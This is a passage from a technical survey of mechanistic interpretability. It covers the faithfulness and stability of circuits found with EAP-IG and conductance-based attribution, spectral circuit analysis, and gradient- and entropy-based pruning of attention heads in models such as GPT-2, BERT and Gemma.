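Both measures also depend mostly on very large circuits. Circuits with at least 50% of the edges make up half the range of the integral, while those with at most 1% of the edges make up only 1% of it. This explains how edge attribution patching could score a nearly perfect 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, although Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits levelled off at 60% faithfulness. If every circuit with up to 3% of the edges were only 60% faithful, that would add 0.012 to the distance.

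Measured patching effects gave the best result for GPT-2 small but a poor one for Qwen. Because these measurements took so long, Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for them, which may explain the difference. They also note that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

The type of ablation that the scores estimate also had a large effect. The benchmark ablates edges by inserting activations from another prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 small, gradient scores that estimate this kind of ablation had a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for those that estimate mean ablation.

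### Different samples of the same prompts

Repeating the whole procedure on new prompts of the same kind may produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard reported this for EAP-IG in *Mechanistic interpretability as statistical estimation* (2025), and found that rewording the prompts also changed the circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace part of the variation between sets of similar prompts to the way EAP-IG weights its steps in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026).

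Because EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the overall change in the activation, every step has equal weight, even if most of the change occurs in one of them. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \cdot \big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there. The method is called conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. In the earlier example where $h = x^2$ and $L = h^2$, EAP-IG gave a score of $2/3$ for a change of 1. With enough steps, CEAP gives 1.

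This can correct the order of two edges. If a second, linear path contributes 0.8 to the metric, EAP-IG ranks it above the path that contributes 1. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks such paths correctly when their contributions add up. The proof doesn't cover paths that interact, so it doesn't guarantee correct rankings when paths are redundant.

CEAP and EAP-IG were tested on four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than tasks. For each task, four samples of 1,000 prompts were drawn from a set of about 10,000. Each method was used to find a circuit for each sample, and its stability was measured by the overlap between every pair of its circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful,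 so CEAP improved only stability.

### Different wording

Rewording a prompt causes larger changes in the circuit, and a better score doesn't remove them. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts built from several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

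Averaging scores over several templates can mix circuits that the model never uses together. Wu and colleagues argue that because a task can be worded in countless ways, a single complete circuit for it may be impossible to find. In one experiment, they patched a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs from one prompt into another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs instead. But several of the subject–verb agreement templates shared a circuit, so there may be far fewer distinct circuits than possible wordings.

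They also examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, which other researchers had found to have smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. This overlap may have increased only because a sparser model has fewer parts to use for everything it does.

### Faithfulness on a single prompt

A circuit that is faithful on average can score very poorly on individual prompts. On one prompt, the faithfulness error (0 is perfect) was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for one with more edges.

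Wu and colleagues attribute most of these extreme values to the denominator. Suppose the metric differs by 0.80 between the clean and corrupted prompts in the full model and by 0.82 in the circuit, so the faithfulness is 1.025. On another prompt the differences are 0.01 and 0.03, so the circuit is again off by 0.02, but its faithfulness is 3. The average of the two ratios is about 2, which suggests a very poor circuit. Adding the differences before dividing gives $0.85/0.81 \approx 1.05$.

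Hanna and colleagues' formula compares overall performance on a task, so it largely avoids the problem. Researchers comparing individual prompts can use the difference between the circuit and the full model without dividing it. When Wu and colleagues did this, the prompts with the worst ratios no longer had the largest errors.

### Circuits that serve every task

Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They kept the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples. They then set a task's circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the circuits of five other tasks.

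For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG scores, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, so these circuits were much more task-specific, although few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. IOI was an exception: ablating its neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. Sparse features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

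The lack of specificity arises partly because whole MLP blocks are scored alongside single heads. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top 10% for an example contains about 23 components. In the EAP-IG circuits of the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components were MLP blocks. Circuits drawn mostly from so few MLP blocks have to overlap, whatever the tasks are. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks.

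The cut-offs also affect how stable a circuit appears. For heads and MLP blocks, the median share of 88.6% given earlier rose to 98.0% when each example's list was expanded from the top 10% of components to the top 30%. With the lists kept at 10%, the average share was only 38.5% when a component had to appear in every example's list.

### Finding circuits without corrupted prompts

A researcher can avoid choosing a corrupted prompt by looking for what the gradients of similar clean prompts have in common. *Beyond Patching* proposes a method of this kind, called spectral circuit analysis. It scores heads and MLP weight matrices as follows:

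1. Prepare 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for every paraphrase, and average over the five.
3. For each attention or MLP block, stack the 100 averages into a matrix. Use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength, to find the few directions that account for 95% of its squared size.
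4. Score each head or weight matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times a measure of how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across examples.

Averaging over paraphrases should cancel the effects of wording and leave the effects of the task. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting rankings of heads were about as good as those from edge attribution patching and EAP-IG, and better among the top ten heads on four tasks. On IOI, the top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two from that circuit. Ranking heads by gradient magnitude alone did little better than chance.

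The method still needs some contrast. Its loss is a difference in logits or probabilities, so the researcher has to name a wrong answer, and the evaluation uses corrupted prompts. The paper describes that evaluation inconsistently. One passage describes restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, and another describes putting corrupted activations into a clean one, which can rank components differently. The main results measure the quality of the rankings, but not how much they change when the researcher writes new paraphrases.

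### Pruning attention heads

Michel and colleagues first removed heads one at a time. In the encoder of their translation model, removing a head had a statistically significant effect on translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for four of those eight, quality improved. Most heads were therefore dispensable as long as all the others remained.

They then removed heads from the whole model in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest gradient scores. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply after that. In the translation model, the attention that connects the source sentence to the translation failed when it lost more than 60% of its heads, while the other two types of attention still worked reasonably well with 80% removed. Removing half of BERT's heads increased its speed by up to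 17.5%, but only when it processed many examples at once.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, saw similar sharp drops in BERT on two language-understanding tasks. They argue that the gradient score ignores how a head distributes its attention, and add a term for attention entropy:

$$E = -\sum_j s_j \log s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. Over four positions, equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1, the combined score is

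$$\alpha\, \hat I_h + (1 - \alpha)(1 - \hat E_h),$$

where $\hat I_h$ is the rescaled gradient score used by Michel and colleagues. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a head with a gradient score of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.1 gets 0.55. A head with a gradient score of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.9 gets 0.25, so it goes first despite its larger gradient score. Choi and colleagues report improvements of up to 15.2% in model quality over the gradient score alone.

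Their explanation is doubtful, because later layers receive only a head's output. If two heads in the same layer have the same output, removing either one has the same effect, even if their attention patterns differ. Entropy can help only if it predicts something else, such as how much a head will matter on new inputs or after other heads are removed. Choi and colleagues also tune $\alpha$ for each task and level of pruning, which gives the combined score an advantage over methods that have no parameters to tune.

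### Scores that go out of date

One would expect sharp drops if the scores stop being valid as heads are removed. In the earlier example of two redundant components with outputs of 0.9, removing one raises the other's score from 0.09 to 0.9. A ranking made before pruning still places the remaining component near the bottom, so it may be removed next. Scores can also fall, because a head that matters only when a later head uses its output becomes useless once that later head is removed.

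Removing one component can change the importance of the others, so a pruning method can recompute the scores after each removal. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) deletes the lowest-scoring head, calculates new gradients in the smaller model and repeats. For a model with 144 heads, this takes up to 144 rounds, each with one forward and one backward pass over the data. Ablating the remaining heads one at a time in each round would take up to 10,440 forward passes. The paper reports an accuracy of 90.08% with about 80% of BERT's heads removed, compared with 96.82% for the full model.

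Their score is not gradient times activation. For each head, they multiply the gradient norms of its query, key and value weights:

$$S_h = \lVert G_Q \rVert \, \lVert G_K \rVert \, \lVert G_V \rVert.$$

The score is a product, so it is zero whenever any factor is zero. A head with fully saturated attention has zero query and key gradients, so this method would remove it first, even if its output is essential. Recomputing the score doesn't help while the head's attention stays saturated. Choi and colleagues' entropy term would tend to protect the same head.

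Guo and Sheridan compare their method with random removal and with a ranking by attention entropy. Neither baseline uses gradients, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of recomputing scores from the benefit of using gradients. A direct test would prune the same model twice using Michel and colleagues' score, once with a fixed ranking and once with a new ranking after every removal.
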